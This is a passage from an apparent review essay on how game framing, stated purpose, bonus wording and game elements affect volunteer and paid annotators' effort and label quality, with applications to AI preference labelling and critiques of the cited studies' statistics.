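Players have their own views on whether competition is good for science. In *Getting it Right or Being Top Rank*, Ponti, Hillman and colleagues (2018) spent a year studying the public forums of Foldit and Galaxy Zoo. Galaxy Zoo volunteers classify pictures of galaxies, and the organisers did not design the project as a game. The researchers searched 12,606 Foldit posts and 674,350 Galaxy Zoo posts for words such as "science" and "game" appearing close together, then chose 15 Foldit threads and five Galaxy Zoo threads for detailed analysis.

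Most of the Galaxy Zoo volunteers who discussed ranking participants thought it would harm the science and spoil the fun. "We're part of a great scientific project not a game", one wrote. Some volunteers had nevertheless ranked themselves by the number of galaxies each had classified. When someone proposed a more elaborate ranking based on quality, several volunteers objected, including some who had posted their own numbers. They said they had only been doing it for fun.

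Foldit players generally accepted that there should be a score but argued about whether it measured the right thing. One complained of false positives, solutions that scored well but did not match the real protein. Another pointed out that a low-scoring solution had led to the game's greatest success, the structure of a protein from a monkey virus. Players worked out that structure in ten days, after scientists had been stuck on it for 15 years. A third said that without analysis of the results afterwards, players were just chasing high scores in a video game, whether or not their solutions made sense.

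Rank also affected what Foldit players told each other. Some teams did not share their best "recipes", which are scripts that automate part of the folding. One player admitted to guarding the best techniques "rather jealously" and sharing mainly the "second-tier" ones, while recognising that Foldit was supposed to benefit science as a whole. This player read Foldit both as a game, which gave a reason to withhold techniques, and as research, which gave a reason to share them.

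Forum posts cannot show how common these views are, because most players never post and the search targeted discussions of games and science. A single researcher coded each project's threads. The difference between the projects is also hard to interpret, because project staff wrote 61 of the 194 posts in the chosen Galaxy Zoo threads (31%), compared with 39 of 324 in the Foldit threads (12%). Galaxy Zoo's staff and moderators often argued against game features themselves. Volunteers may have picked up the attitude from them, or people who dislike contests may have preferred Galaxy Zoo to begin with.

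### Science games and paid annotation, point by point

The table compares the two science games with paid preference labelling. A paid job that asks people to find pedestrians in photographs would resemble Project Discovery in the last two rows.

| | Foldit | Project Discovery | Paid preference labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people know the purpose? | Yes, though some doubt that the score serves it | The organisers announced it, but the game also tells a fictional story | They know it is a job, but may not know which model the labels will train |
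| Can they leave? | Freely | Freely, and carry on with the main game | Yes, but they lose income |
| What do they receive? | Points and rank | In-game rewards | Money |
| What checks the answer? | A scoring formula, then sometimes a laboratory | The image, which experts can examine again | Other people's choices, and check items for obvious cases |
| Is there a right answer? | Yes for a natural protein; a new design can fold or fail | Yes | Often not |

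Knowing what a task is for can itself motivate people to do it. *Games as a Platform for Student Participation in Authentic Scientific Research* (Magnussen, Hansen and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial of Quantum Moves in three Danish school classes. In the first class, five of the seven students who returned the questionnaire chose taking part in real research as one of the most interesting things about the game. The other 13 students did not return it, so the figure may mostly reflect the keenest students. One student in the second class liked having a real chance to help build a quantum computer, but also played more because friends were getting more points. Paid annotators could have a similar motive if they cared about the product, but they have little reason to care if the client does not disclose what the labels are for.

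The freedom to leave affects whose labels end up in the data. A bored Foldit player can close the game and contribute nothing more, while a bored annotator who needs the money may stay and click through another 200 pairs. Science games are not always voluntary, however. The Quantum Dreams students were in a school lesson, and many students signed up for Quantum Moves because their class required it. Those Quantum Moves students were especially likely to stop playing soon afterwards. Because taking part is less voluntary in a classroom, it is in this respect a better model of paid work than a public science game, though the students had no wages to lose.

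Pay per item rewards speed, whereas a Quantum Dreams player who rushes spills the atom and loses time. Game designers can set the scoring to penalise haste, but a requester can use wages to do the same only if they can recognise a hasty answer. They often can for factual labels, but seldom for a close call between two decent replies.

When annotators check each other's work, a misreading that most of them share looks like good agreement. In Foldit, by contrast, a bad protein design would not fold even if all the players believed in it.

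### Which findings could carry over to paid annotation

People can lose sight of a task's purpose soon after someone explains it, and this is the Quantum Dreams result most likely to apply to paid labelling. It requires only ordinary forgetting and an absorbing screen, and paid annotators have both. If the result does apply, explaining the purpose once in the guidelines will not be enough. A requester could easily check by asking annotators, fifteen minutes into a session, what their choices are for. Comparing their answers with their labels would then be important, since the Danish study did not do this.

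Paid annotators probably mix frames too, since most of the students who answered used more than one kind of explanation within a single page. But the claim that switching between frames helps has too little support, even for the students, to justify designing an annotation platform around it. The link with autonomy is more interesting but ambiguous, and it could mean something different in a paid job, where the guidelines may be intended to limit the annotator's freedom to interpret the task.

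Some of what Foldit players said about rank would apply to any leaderboard. Annotators who compete would have the same reason to keep useful tricks to themselves and to wonder whether the score measures anything that matters. Secrecy slows the shared search for better solutions in Foldit, but it may help in preference labelling, where researchers usually want independent judgments.

The good results from Foldit do not carry over to preference data, because they depend on the laboratory and on a score that mostly reflects physics. A company that buys chatbot comparisons also cannot count on people leaving their rewards unspent out of a wish to help science. Project Discovery is the most useful precedent for paid work that asks where something is in a picture. Its players could believe a story about alien DNA and still label correctly, but an annotator choosing between two replies has to know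 who the reply is for.

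## Changing only what people are told about a task

Foldit and a paid comparison job differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of how people understand a task. Several experiments come closer by changing only the description of a task. Psychologists often call such a description a "framing", but it is not a frame in Goffman's sense, because people may disbelieve it, forget it or never read it.

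### Enjoyment

Lieberoth (2015), in *Shallow Gamification*, recruited 90 psychology students to discuss why satisfaction with their department was low. They sat at tables of five or six. One student read out an issue and led a short discussion. The students at the table then rated the issue's importance and their own arguments, and the next student took over.

In the Gamification Research Network's *Dressing Activities as a Game is Enough to Shift Motivation*, Lieberoth explains that students were randomly assigned to one of three versions of the task. Some worked from neatly laid-out worksheets. Others had a colourful board, glossy cards and playing pieces, and moved their pieces according to the ratings, so they could get ahead of each other. The rest had a mock game with the same board and cards, but each player moved one square per turn whatever the ratings were.

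Both board groups found the activity more interesting and enjoyable than the worksheet group did, and the two board groups did not differ significantly from each other. All three groups thought the activity equally important and useful. Lieberoth also asked how game-like the activity felt, a separate check that studies of framing should include. The working game scored highest, then the mock game, then the worksheets.

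The experiment was too small to establish Lieberoth's conclusion that the look of a game has almost as much psychological power as its rules. *Label It a "Game" to Get Gamification Benefits* (NeoAcademic, 2014), by Richard Landers, another gamification researcher, gives group sizes of 23, 22 and 25, which add up to 70 rather than 90. With 22 students in one board group and 25 in the other, a difference had to be at least about 0.8 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The observed difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in favour of the working game, so the rules could have added a fair amount of enjoyment without the study detecting it.

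Landers also points out that there were only three or four tables in each condition. Students at the same table affect one another's enjoyment, as when one funny student improves the hour for everyone there. Suppose a fifth of the variation in enjoyment came from the table rather than the individual. With six students to a table, the effective sample shrinks by a factor of 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, so 23 students provide about as much information as 12 independent ones.

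His main objection is that a board is itself a game element. A cleaner test would have changed only one sentence, such as "You're about to play a game." Lieberoth accepts that the wording of the instructions, the attractive materials or something else could have produced the effect.

*The Effects of Framing in Gamification* (Brühlmann, 2016) came closer to that test and found the opposite. People attempted a difficult puzzle that was described to them as a task, a meaningful task, a game, or a test of cognitive abilities. Calling the puzzle a game did not raise intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something because it is interesting or enjoyable. Among people who failed the puzzle, intrinsic motivation did not differ between the four descriptions.

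The two results are compatible if the board and cards produced the effect in Lieberoth's study and the word "game" has little effect by itself. Or failing may feel much the same whatever the activity is called, which would matter less in preference labelling, where annotators seldom learn that they have failed. Brühlmann also found that people who valued the activity, and who felt that they had a free choice in it, completed more extra rounds. But these feelings, like consent in the sales game, were not randomly assigned.

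### Amount of work

Lieberoth's students enjoyed the task more in both board groups, but those groups got through fewer issues than the worksheet group. According to NeoAcademic, Lieberoth suspected that the playful presentation had removed some of the "grit" of goal-directed work. That may be right, but moving pieces and passing cards also takes time, and the board groups may have discussed each issue more thoroughly.

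The researchers then announced that the session was over but asked everyone to stay in their seats. They told the students they could carry on if they liked, and secretly watched how long they did so, as ScienceNordic reported. The groups did not differ in how long they carried on. Lieberoth calls these behavioural data "a bit muddy", so they are weak evidence either way.

A stated purpose had a clearer effect in a real labelling job. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India, who did not know they were in an experiment. The job was to click on the exact centre of all 90 cells in a medical image, which took about five minutes. Pay fell by one cent per image, from ten cents for the first to a minimum of two cents, and workers could stop after any image.

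Everyone first watched a training video they could not skip. In one group, people heard that they were marking "cancerous tumor cells" for researchers who had more images than they could label, and they were thanked for helping. A second group heard only about "objects of interest". A third group also marked "objects of interest", but they were warned that the system would not record their work.

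| | Tumour cells | No stated purpose | Work discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Completed five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Average rating of the task as meaningful (out of 5) | 4.37 | 3.54 | 3.44 |

The tumour group did significantly more than the group with no stated purpose on both measures of output. The discard group did less than the group with no stated purpose, but the difference was not quite significant for starting and not significant for continuing. These differences may understate the effect of purpose, because some workers came up with a purpose themselves. One worker who was told only about "objects" wrote that they were probably cells, "so I guess that was kind of interesting".

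Mekler, Tuch and colleagues (2013), in *Disassembling Gamification*, found no such increase. They asked 172 people to tag 15 abstract paintings with words describing each painting's mood. Half of the conditions included a score that rose by 100 points for every tag. Separately, half included an explanation that the tags would help computers sort images by emotion and so advance science. People who saw points typed more tags, and points accounted for about 7.5% of the variation in the number of tags. Being told the scientific purpose made no difference to the number (p = .995), although people who were told it thought the task more valuable.

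The two studies may have found different results because only one let people choose when to stop. Chandler and Kapelner's workers decided after every image whether to do another for less money, while everyone in Mekler and colleagues' experiment had the same 15 paintings. People may work longer for a good cause without typing more about each picture.

Reported motivation was a poor guide to output in the tagging experiment. Giving annotators points, telling them the scientific purpose, or doing both raised their reported motivation by about the same amount compared with doing neither, but only points increased the number of tags. A requester who tested the designs by asking annotators how much they enjoyed the task would have had no reason to prefer points to purpose.

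The description can also affect output by suggesting how many other people are helping. *Investigating the Impact of 'Emphasis Frames' and Social Loafing on Player Motivation* (Kaufman, Flanagan and Punjasthitkul, 2016) compared three invitations to Zen Tag, a game in which players type words describing pictures from libraries and museums. Visitors to a college library saw one of three messages, followed by an invitation to play an image-tagging game. Over four pictures, players typed an average of 9.64 tags after "Have fun!", 9.98 after "Help the library!" and 6.55 after "Join a growing community!".

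The researchers suspected social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when many people share a job. In a second study, on the website of another university's library, they therefore varied the apparent size of the crowd:

| Invitation | Average number of tags | Chose to play again |
|---|---|---|
| No extra wording | 10.17 | 33% |
| A growing community | 8.31 | 21% |
| One among hundreds to tag this image | 7.44 | 17% |
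| One of the few to tag this image | 11.86 | 51% |

The pattern is plausible, but the paper's statistics are inconsistent. In the first study, the averages and standard deviations imply that the community invitation reduced output by more than one standard deviation, but the reported effect size is 0.45. The reported test result, F(2, 139) = 2.87, corresponds to a p-value of about .06, although the paper states that it is below .05. The paper also reports 141 participants, but its group sizes add up to 121.

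If the effect is real, it is a problem for preference labelling, because developers often want several people to judge the same pair of replies. Annotators who know that four others will see the pair may leave the careful reading to them. Kaufman and colleagues note the same problem in tagging games. Their study is less useful for comparing games with work, since every invitation called the activity a game. Still, "Have fun!" and "Help the library!" led to almost the same number of tags.

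### Accuracy

Workers labelled more cells when the task mentioned tumours, but their labels were not much more accurate. Chandler and Kapelner measured the share of cells that workers clicked within two pixels of the true centre. This share was only 0.7 percentage points higher in the tumour group than in the group given no purpose, a difference well within chance. Among American workers it was 3.9 points higher, a borderline significant difference, and among Indian workers it was no higher.

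The discard group's share was 7.2 points lower, about a third of a standard deviation. The true effect may be larger, because more people in that group left without finishing an image, and the researchers presume that those people would have been the least careful.

The discard group did not find the task significantly less meaningful than the group with no stated purpose, at least among workers who stayed to answer the survey. A loss of meaning may therefore not explain why the discard group's work was less precise. Chandler and Kapelner offer a simpler explanation, that people have no reason to be precise when they know nobody will check their work. A game description could make annotators less precise in the same way if they took it to mean that nobody would use their answers, even if they enjoyed the task.

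The accuracy measure counted how many real cells workers found, but not how often they clicked on something that was not a cell. A worker who marked every doubtful speck for fear of missing a cancer would not have lost accuracy. The measure therefore could not show whether the word "tumour" changed how readily people marked borderline cases.

In the painting experiment, Mekler and colleagues counted a tag as sensible if it appeared in a German dictionary with more than 1.3 million entries. This is a low standard, since "bicycle" would count as a sensible tag for a painting's mood. Telling participants that the task had a scientific purpose raised the share of sensible tags from about 93% to about 94%. The researchers report this increase as significant (χ² = 6.46; the usual threshold is 3.84), but their test treats every tag as independent, even though one person can produce dozens of nonsense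 tags.

Suppose each person typed 80 tags, and tags from the same person had a correlation of 0.05. A rough correction would divide the test statistic by 1 + 79 × 0.05, or about five. This would reduce it from 6.46 to about 1.3, which is no longer significant.

Telling people the purpose also increased the number of emotional words, which the task asked for, and this result is much stronger. The same correction lowers the statistic from 93.39 to about 19, still far above the threshold. However, the explanation mentioned sorting images by emotion, which reminded people what kind of word to type. They may have followed the instructions better because the instructions were clearer rather than because they cared about science.

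Mekler and colleagues cite another experiment in which workers who thought they were helping a non-profit organisation did better work but not more of it, whereas Chandler and Kapelner's tumour group did more work without doing it better. A good cause seems to help, but the results conflict on whether it improves the quality of the work or increases the amount.

### Reporting a fact or judging a violation

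The description of a task can make people try harder, and it can also change the standard they apply to borderline cases. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this second effect in *Judging facts, judging norms*, using four invented rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in blocks of flats and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features. For example, a meal with a high sugar content broke the meal policy.

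One group of Mechanical Turk workers saw no rule and answered yes or no to whether each of three features was present. If a worker said yes to any of them, the researchers recorded a violation. Another group read the rule, decided whether the picture or comment broke it, and then selected the features that justified their decision. The researchers collected 20 judgments per item from each group, for 2,000 items under each rule.

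The workers who reported facts produced more violations than the other group, though both methods should produce the same number if people settle the facts and then apply the rule. The gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than eight for clothing and comments. The share of individual items on which the groups differed significantly ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. Among meals where at least 20% of the fact group disagreed with the rest of the group, that share was about 63%.

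Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm somebody. A short calculation shows how this would work. Let p be the probability, in the annotator's own mind, that a dog counts as "large". Saying yes leads to the smaller expected loss when

p > F / (F + M)

where F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss. For someone who is only describing a picture, the two mistakes are about equally bad, so the threshold is 0.5. An annotator who is 60% sure says yes. If wrongly accusing the owner seems twice as bad as missing a violation, the threshold rises to two thirds, and the same annotator looking at the same dog says no.

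Part of the gap could come from the number of questions each group answered. The fact group answered three, any one of which could produce a violation, while the rule group gave a single verdict. If people wrongly say yes to a question 5% of the time, a harmless item has a 1 − 0.95³ = 14% chance of counting as a violation in the fact group and a 5% chance in the rule group. On part of the data, the researchers tested whether it mattered if the rule group judged the violation before or after the features, or if the question was about complying with the rule instead of breaking it. Neither made a significant difference, but these checks don't account for the difference in the number of questions.

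A third group tests the effect of the description more directly, because these workers answered the same factual questions as the first group but were also told what the answers were for, such as deciding whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". On average, their labels for meals and dogs did not differ significantly from those of workers without this context. With 40,000 judgments per condition, the study would very likely have detected a large average effect. The added context did affect labels for clothing and comments.

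Adding the context did not always bring the labels closer to direct judgments about the rule. For comments, the share of items whose labels differed significantly from those judgments rose from about 4% without the context to about 10% with it. A requester who explains a task's purpose might therefore change the labels without getting the ones that the purpose calls for.

### Telling people that their choices will train an AI

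The closest work to preference labelling uses the ultimatum game, a standard task in economics. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, in which case neither gets anything. The second player's choice has no correct answer, just as a preference between two poems has none, although someone who wants only money should accept any offer above zero.

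In the first experiment in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people each accepted or rejected 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Some offers came from a person and some from an AI. Participants were randomly assigned to be told or not told that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. Everyone had a small reason to accept, because they received a bonus of 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $3 offer could therefore cost them at most 15 cents.

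People who believed they were training an AI rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the control group did. The test result implies a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. The two groups responded similarly to offers of $4 or more.

Participants might have rejected low offers only to get better offers for themselves later. A second experiment, with about 330 people, therefore added a group who knew that other participants would meet the AI they trained. This group also rejected more low offers than the control group, by about 0.69 standard deviations, compared with about 0.62 for the group training an AI they would meet themselves. The two training groups did not differ significantly. WashU TRIADS's *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior* reports very similar results from a further version in which nobody in the study was going to meet the AI.

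Besides getting a different description of the task, people in the training groups saw a picture of a webcam and a line of text on every round stating that the offer would train an AI. The control group saw neither. Some participants may have become stricter because they felt watched, and a version with the text but no webcam would help to test this. The researchers also left participants to guess how the AI would learn from them.

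Participants' motives are uncertain too. Kool, one of the researchers, says in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that the team did not ask about motives, and that the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to turn down unfair offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three follow-up experiments in which the AI was learning to respond to proposals instead of making them. A calculating participant who expected to make proposals to that AI should have accepted low offers, which would have earned money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers later. People rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers infer that participants relied more on intuition than on a plan.

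After the five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) invited people to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI before still rejected unfair offers more often. The researchers call this a habit, though some people may just have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices.

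It is not obvious which group gave developers the better data. The control group showed what people accept when only their own few cents are at stake, while the training groups may have shown how people would like an AI to behave. An annotator comparing chatbot replies could face the same choice. She might enjoy a flattering reply but not want a chatbot to flatter everybody, so her label would depend on whether she was thinking of the chatbot's future users.

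Studies that compare labelling described as a game with labelling described as a job can avoid this lasting effect by giving each description to a separate group of annotators. Using the same annotators for both saves money because it requires fewer people, but if the first description continues to influence them after the second replaces it, the difference between the two sets of labels will understate the effect of the description.

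### The wording of a bonus

Emotion labels fall somewhere between facts and preferences, since a tweet has an author who felt something, but nobody can look up what it was. Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016), in *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, had 1,135 Mechanical Turk workers choose the main emotion behind each of ten tweets, from a list of 20 emotions plus "none" and "other". Everyone earned 50 cents and could qualify for a bonus of ten cents. Only the stated condition for the bonus varied. In the six versions, workers had to:

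- demonstrate additional effort;
- be extremely accurate according to experts;
- win the approval of professors;
- agree with other workers;
- give answers "more surprisingly common" among workers than predicted;
- agree with other workers and be novel at the same time.

Half of the design used easy tweets, on which the wording had no significant effect. The other half used tweets that were sarcastic, confusing or full of negations. On these, the wording affected how far workers agreed with each other (p < 10⁻⁷). Agreement was highest among workers asked for answers that were novel but also agreed with others' answers, and lowest among those who had read only about extra effort.

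The wording had a weaker effect on correctness (p = .033). Correctness here mostly measured agreement as well, because the researchers defined the right answers by pooling the workers' own labels. The evidence that the winning version beat the runner-up is also weak (p = .045). Six versions allow 15 pairwise comparisons, so at least one p-value that low could easily arise by chance.

Workers reported the same enjoyment, understanding and mental effort under all six versions, so any effect of the wording did not come through enjoyment. Because each version promised money for a different kind of answer, the experiment changed what workers believed about the scoring, not what kind of activity they thought they were doing.

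### Game descriptions and work descriptions

Changing the description of a task can change the labels, even if the pictures, tweets or offers stay the same. The contrasts in these experiments show that calling the task a game would not necessarily change the labels.

| Experiment | What the descriptions contrasted | A game against work? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberoth | Board-game materials or worksheets | Roughly | Enjoyment, issues discussed |
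| Brühlmann | Task, meaningful task, game or test | Roughly | Motivation, extra rounds |
| Mekler and colleagues | A scientific purpose or none | No | Motivation, number and quality of tags |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Reasons to play and size of the crowd | No, always a game | Number of tags, replays |
| Chandler and Kapelner | Tumour cells, no purpose or discarded work | No, always paid work | Amount of work, accuracy |
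| Balagopalan and colleagues | Facts or rule violations | No, always paid work | Labels |
| Treiman and colleagues | Training an AI or no mention of it | No, always the same bargaining game for money | Choices |
| Madjiheurem and colleagues | Conditions for a bonus | No, always paid work | Agreement between labels |

The studies that compared a game with something more like work did not collect labels. Those that found changes in labels or choices varied the purpose, the consequences or the bonus instead. An older experiment, which *Play and Productivity* attributes to Glynn (1994), did compare play with work and examined what people produced. Glynn described a work task to college students as either play or work, and the students were more creative when they thought of it as play. Creativity would be welcome in someone thinking up tags for a painting, but less so in an annotator who is supposed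 to apply the same guidelines to every pair of replies.

It is still reasonable to guess that what holds for a task's stated purpose also holds for calling it a game, because people may take the word "game" to mean that mistakes hurt nobody. The formula from the dog example shows how this could matter. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about chest pain. One reply urges an immediate visit to a doctor, and the other explains warmly that it is probably heartburn. An annotator thinks there is a 20% chance that the pain is serious. If she imagines a real patient and considers false reassurance ten times as bad as needless alarm, she should choose the cautious reply whenever that chance exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If she thinks it is only a game and both mistakes are equally harmless, the threshold is 50% and she picks the warm reply.

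A requester could separate playfulness from assumed low stakes by telling annotators, "This is a game, and a hospital will use your answers." If these annotators chose the same replies as people told that the task was a job for a hospital, the assumed stakes would have caused the difference between the game and job descriptions, and playfulness would be harmless. None of the experiments in the table varied playfulness and stakes separately.

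Any effect is most likely to appear on close calls. The wording of the bonus mattered only for difficult tweets, and the gap between facts and violations was generally larger for items that people disagreed about. Suppose a game description shifts choices by ten percentage points on close pairs, which make up 30% of a dataset, and has no effect on the rest. The average shift over all pairs is then three points, and detecting it takes about 11 times as many judgments as detecting a ten-point shift. Researchers would do better to test the descriptions on close pairs alone, identified beforehand using ratings from people who take no part in the experiment.

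## Game elements, payment and label accuracy

When labelling tasks have right answers, researchers can measure whether a game makes the labels more accurate. The comparisons add points, timers or leaderboards rather than just changing the task's description, and some also use different people. Reported effects range from a gain of about 14 percentage points to a loss of roughly half the quality, and much of that variation depends on what else changed along with the game.

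### Points and badges on an unchanged task

Many gamified versions of a task change the task itself, but *Game On?* (Gamboa, Niayeshnia and colleagues, 2026) kept it the same. Workers on Microworkers, a site for small online jobs, looked at five pictures and decided whether the box drawn on each contained a car or part of one. Each session paid ten cents, and workers could do up to three. One version showed only the pictures, while the other added experience points, badges and a progress bar, and let workers take a shortcut through the training.

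The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both missed cars and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × cars found / (2 × cars found + false alarms + missed cars)

The median was 0.89 with and without the game elements, both in a first study of 89 workers and in a repeat with 470. Enjoyment and the number of sessions did not differ significantly either.

The task left little room for improvement. A worker who finds four cars and makes one mistake scores 8/9, or 0.89. Even the workers excluded for inconsistent questionnaire answers had a median score of 0.82. The typical worker also already completed all three sessions. Gamboa and colleagues suggest that clear task design may matter more than game elements in a task this simple.

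Some subgroups seemed to respond to the game elements, but not consistently. In the first study, women's F1 scores were 0.15 higher with the game elements than without them, but the difference was not significant. In the repeat, their scores were 0.14 lower with the game elements, a significant difference even after a correction for the number of tests.

The researchers also do not explain why the repeat had 293 workers in the plain group and only 177 in the game group. Random assignment with equal odds would almost never produce a gap this large. If more workers in the game group quit or failed the questionnaire checks, the two groups may have differed in how careful they were as well as in what they saw.

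*Measuring the Effect of "Bottom-Up" Gamification in a Microtask Setting* (Lessel, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar test with volunteers, so payment played no part in the comparison. The volunteers typed out or categorised lines from shop receipts to help improve text-recognition software. The 22 people with points, badges and a leaderboard got 72.1% of the tasks right, and the 23 people with no game elements got 72.8%. Every completed task earned points whether or not the answer was right, so players could have climbed the leaderboard by rushing, but there is no sign that they did. With so few people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

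Three other groups could choose or customise their game elements. The people who did so completed more than twice as many tasks on average as those working without game elements (82 against 37). They also worked faster, with no significant loss of accuracy. But they had chosen to explore the options, so they may have been keener from the start. Lessel and colleagues checked one form of this explanation and found that, before starting, these people had not said they would do significantly more tasks than the others.

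In *A Gamification Approach for the Improvement of Paid Crowd-Based Labelling* (Walter, Kölle and Collmar, 2022), paid workers labelled 3D models. According to Gamboa and colleagues' summary, workers collected more data with the game elements but labelled less accurately. The increase in output also shrank among workers who did the task repeatedly. Points may therefore encourage people to label more but less accurately when accuracy has more room to fall than in the car task.

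### Games that replace the task

The largest reported loss comes from a game that hardly resembles the original task. *Assessment of crowdsourcing and gamification loss in user-assisted object segmentation* (Carlier, Salvador and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways of getting precise outlines of objects in photographs. One group marked out objects deliberately with a tool called Click'n'Cut. Another group played Ask'nSeek, a game whose players leave traces that software can turn into an outline. The quality of the outlines was roughly half as high with the game.

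Gamboa and colleagues report the explanation that workers concentrated on playing instead of on the outline. That is probably true, but the players were not necessarily careless. They were not trying to outline the object, and the software had to infer the outline from moves they had made for another reason. Those moves may contain less information about where an object ends. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask people to make the same kinds of moves outside a game and run the same software on those moves.

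*Fight or Unite* (Goh, Ang and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of collecting keywords for pictures: a cooperative game, a competitive game and a plain tagging program. People liked both games better than the plain program, but the plain program seemed to produce better tags. The games changed what people were trying to do as well as how much they enjoyed it. In cooperative tagging games such as the ESP Game, for example, a vague word is often the safest way to match a partner.

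Another tagging game, Wordsmith, did better in one experiment and worse in the next. In *Improving Paid Microtasks through Gamification and Adaptive Furtherance Incentives*, Feyisetan, Simperl and colleagues (2015) recruited workers on the job platform CrowdFlower and sent some to a plain version of the task and others to Wordsmith, which had points, levels, badges and a leaderboard. Both versions paid two cents for one picture in the first experiment and ten cents for 11 pictures in the second. The plain task ended there, but players could carry on without further pay. In two versions of the second experiment, players who tried to leave also got an offer, such as a badge or five cents for tagging more pictures.

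| | Workers | Pictures per person | Score against known tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, plain task | 600 | 1 | 42.9% |
| Experiment 1, game | 423 | 32 | 52.5% |
| Experiment 2, plain task | 600 | 11 | 48.4% |
| Experiment 2, game | 514 | 27 | 45.0% |
| Experiment 2, game with random offers to stay | 543 | 33 | 41.2% |
| Experiment 2, game with targeted offers to stay | 454 | 30 | 47.1% |

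The abstract's claim that gamification improved accuracy is true only of the first experiment. In the second, all three versions of the game had lower accuracy than the plain task.

Even the first result is hard to interpret, because the paper describes the score both as "overlap" with the known tags and as "coverage" of them. Overlap would be the share of people's keywords that appear among the known tags, while coverage would be the share of the known tags that people typed, which almost always rises as they type more keywords. Players in the first experiment typed 41,206 keywords, and workers on the plain task typed 1,200.

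Wordsmith also helped players do well on the researchers' measure by giving bonus points for keywords that matched the known tags, rejecting duplicates and non-English words, and letting players skip pictures. A plain form with a spelling check and a skip button might have helped just as much.

### Timers

Many games put players under time pressure, but few paid tasks set more than a generous deadline. *Quality through Flow and Immersion* (Eickhoff, Harris and colleagues, 2012) shows most clearly what happens as the pressure grows. Participants judged whether web pages were relevant to a search topic. In the plain version, a worker saw the whole page with the search terms highlighted and earned two cents per judgment.

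In the game version, a keyword from the page, such as "Eiffel Tower", slid down the screen, and the player steered it into one of four buckets. One bucket stood for the search topic, two for unrelated topics and one for "other". A box in the corner showed the sentence that the keyword came from. Players earned points for agreeing with other players. The game had up to five rounds of ten keywords each, and the keywords fell faster with each round. Workers earned two cents for completing the first round and nothing for the rest.

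Measured against expert judgments, accuracy fell in every round:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72% | 67% | 62% | 60% | 54% |

Speed is the most likely cause, and several workers said they had trouble reading the moving text in time. Tiredness could also have contributed, since the fastest round always came last. Not all players reached round five, and if the better ones were more likely to continue, the true effect of speed is larger than the table suggests. Giving each player the five speeds in random order would separate the effect of speed from that of tiredness.

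An earlier version of the game had no final round, so players concentrated on surviving as long as possible. The researchers came to doubt the labels from the later rounds. The players had understood the game, but they could survive without giving sensible answers.

These players had to read one sentence at a time. Someone comparing two chatbot replies may have to read several hundred words, so a timer that only hurries players in the keyword game could leave them too little time to finish reading. However, fast labelling is not always careless. A timer set well above the time most people need would do little harm, but it would also add little excitement.

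### Many hurried answers instead of a few careful ones

A single judgment from Eickhoff and colleagues' game matched the experts 65% of the time, compared with 73% for the plain task. They still present their game as a success, because it produced far more labels. When they pooled all the judgments for each page, roughly 32 on average, accuracy rose to 82%.

Pooling helps with any kind of label whose errors are at least partly independent. If each of three people is right with probability p, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right with probability

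p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If the 73% for the plain task describes single judgments, a majority vote of three workers would in theory be right 82% of the time, which could match the pooled result from the game. A fair comparison of quality would give both versions the same number of judgments or the same budget.

The game would probably be the better choice on a fixed budget. The researchers paid $27.74 for more than 100,000 game judgments, because players made about 84% of them without pay. They estimate that the same number of judgments per page would have cost $2,104 with the plain task.

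If 31 players were each right 65% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, their majority would be right about 96% of the time. The majority was actually right 82% of the time, which suggests that pooling helped less because players often made the same mistakes, perhaps because a sentence taken out of context misled all of them. The players never saw the whole page, and the researchers did not tell them that they were judging search results, so that the game would not feel like work.

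### Points, feedback and leaderboards

Huang and Fu (2012), in *Systematic Analysis of Output Agreement Games*, tried to find out which parts of a typical game matter besides the timer. They asked 150 Mechanical Turk workers to rate how similar two sentences were in meaning, from 0 (different topics) to 5 (equivalent). Each worker rated 20 pairs for five cents, using one of five versions of the task.

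The feedback version told workers after each rating how close they had come to another worker's answer. The partner version also led them to believe they were working with someone in real time, although the other answers came from earlier workers. The points version rewarded matching answers with points, gave a growing bonus for consecutive matches, penalised answers that were far apart, and had a leaderboard. A rating counted as good if it was less than one point from the average rating in an existing dataset.

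| Version | Good ratings |
|---|---|
| Plain | 59% |
| Feedback | 62% |
| Feedback and a partner | 64% |
| Feedback and points | 69% |
| Feedback, points and a partner | 68% |

Huang and Fu conclude that the points and leaderboard produced the improvement. That is the natural reading, but the experiment does not separate the effects of the points, the penalty and the leaderboard. The evidence is also weaker than the reported significance suggests, because the tests compare individual ratings instead of workers. With 450 ratings in each group, the gap between 59% and 69% is about 3.3 standard errors if all ratings are independent. If ratings from the same worker had a correlation of 0.2, the gap would be about 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

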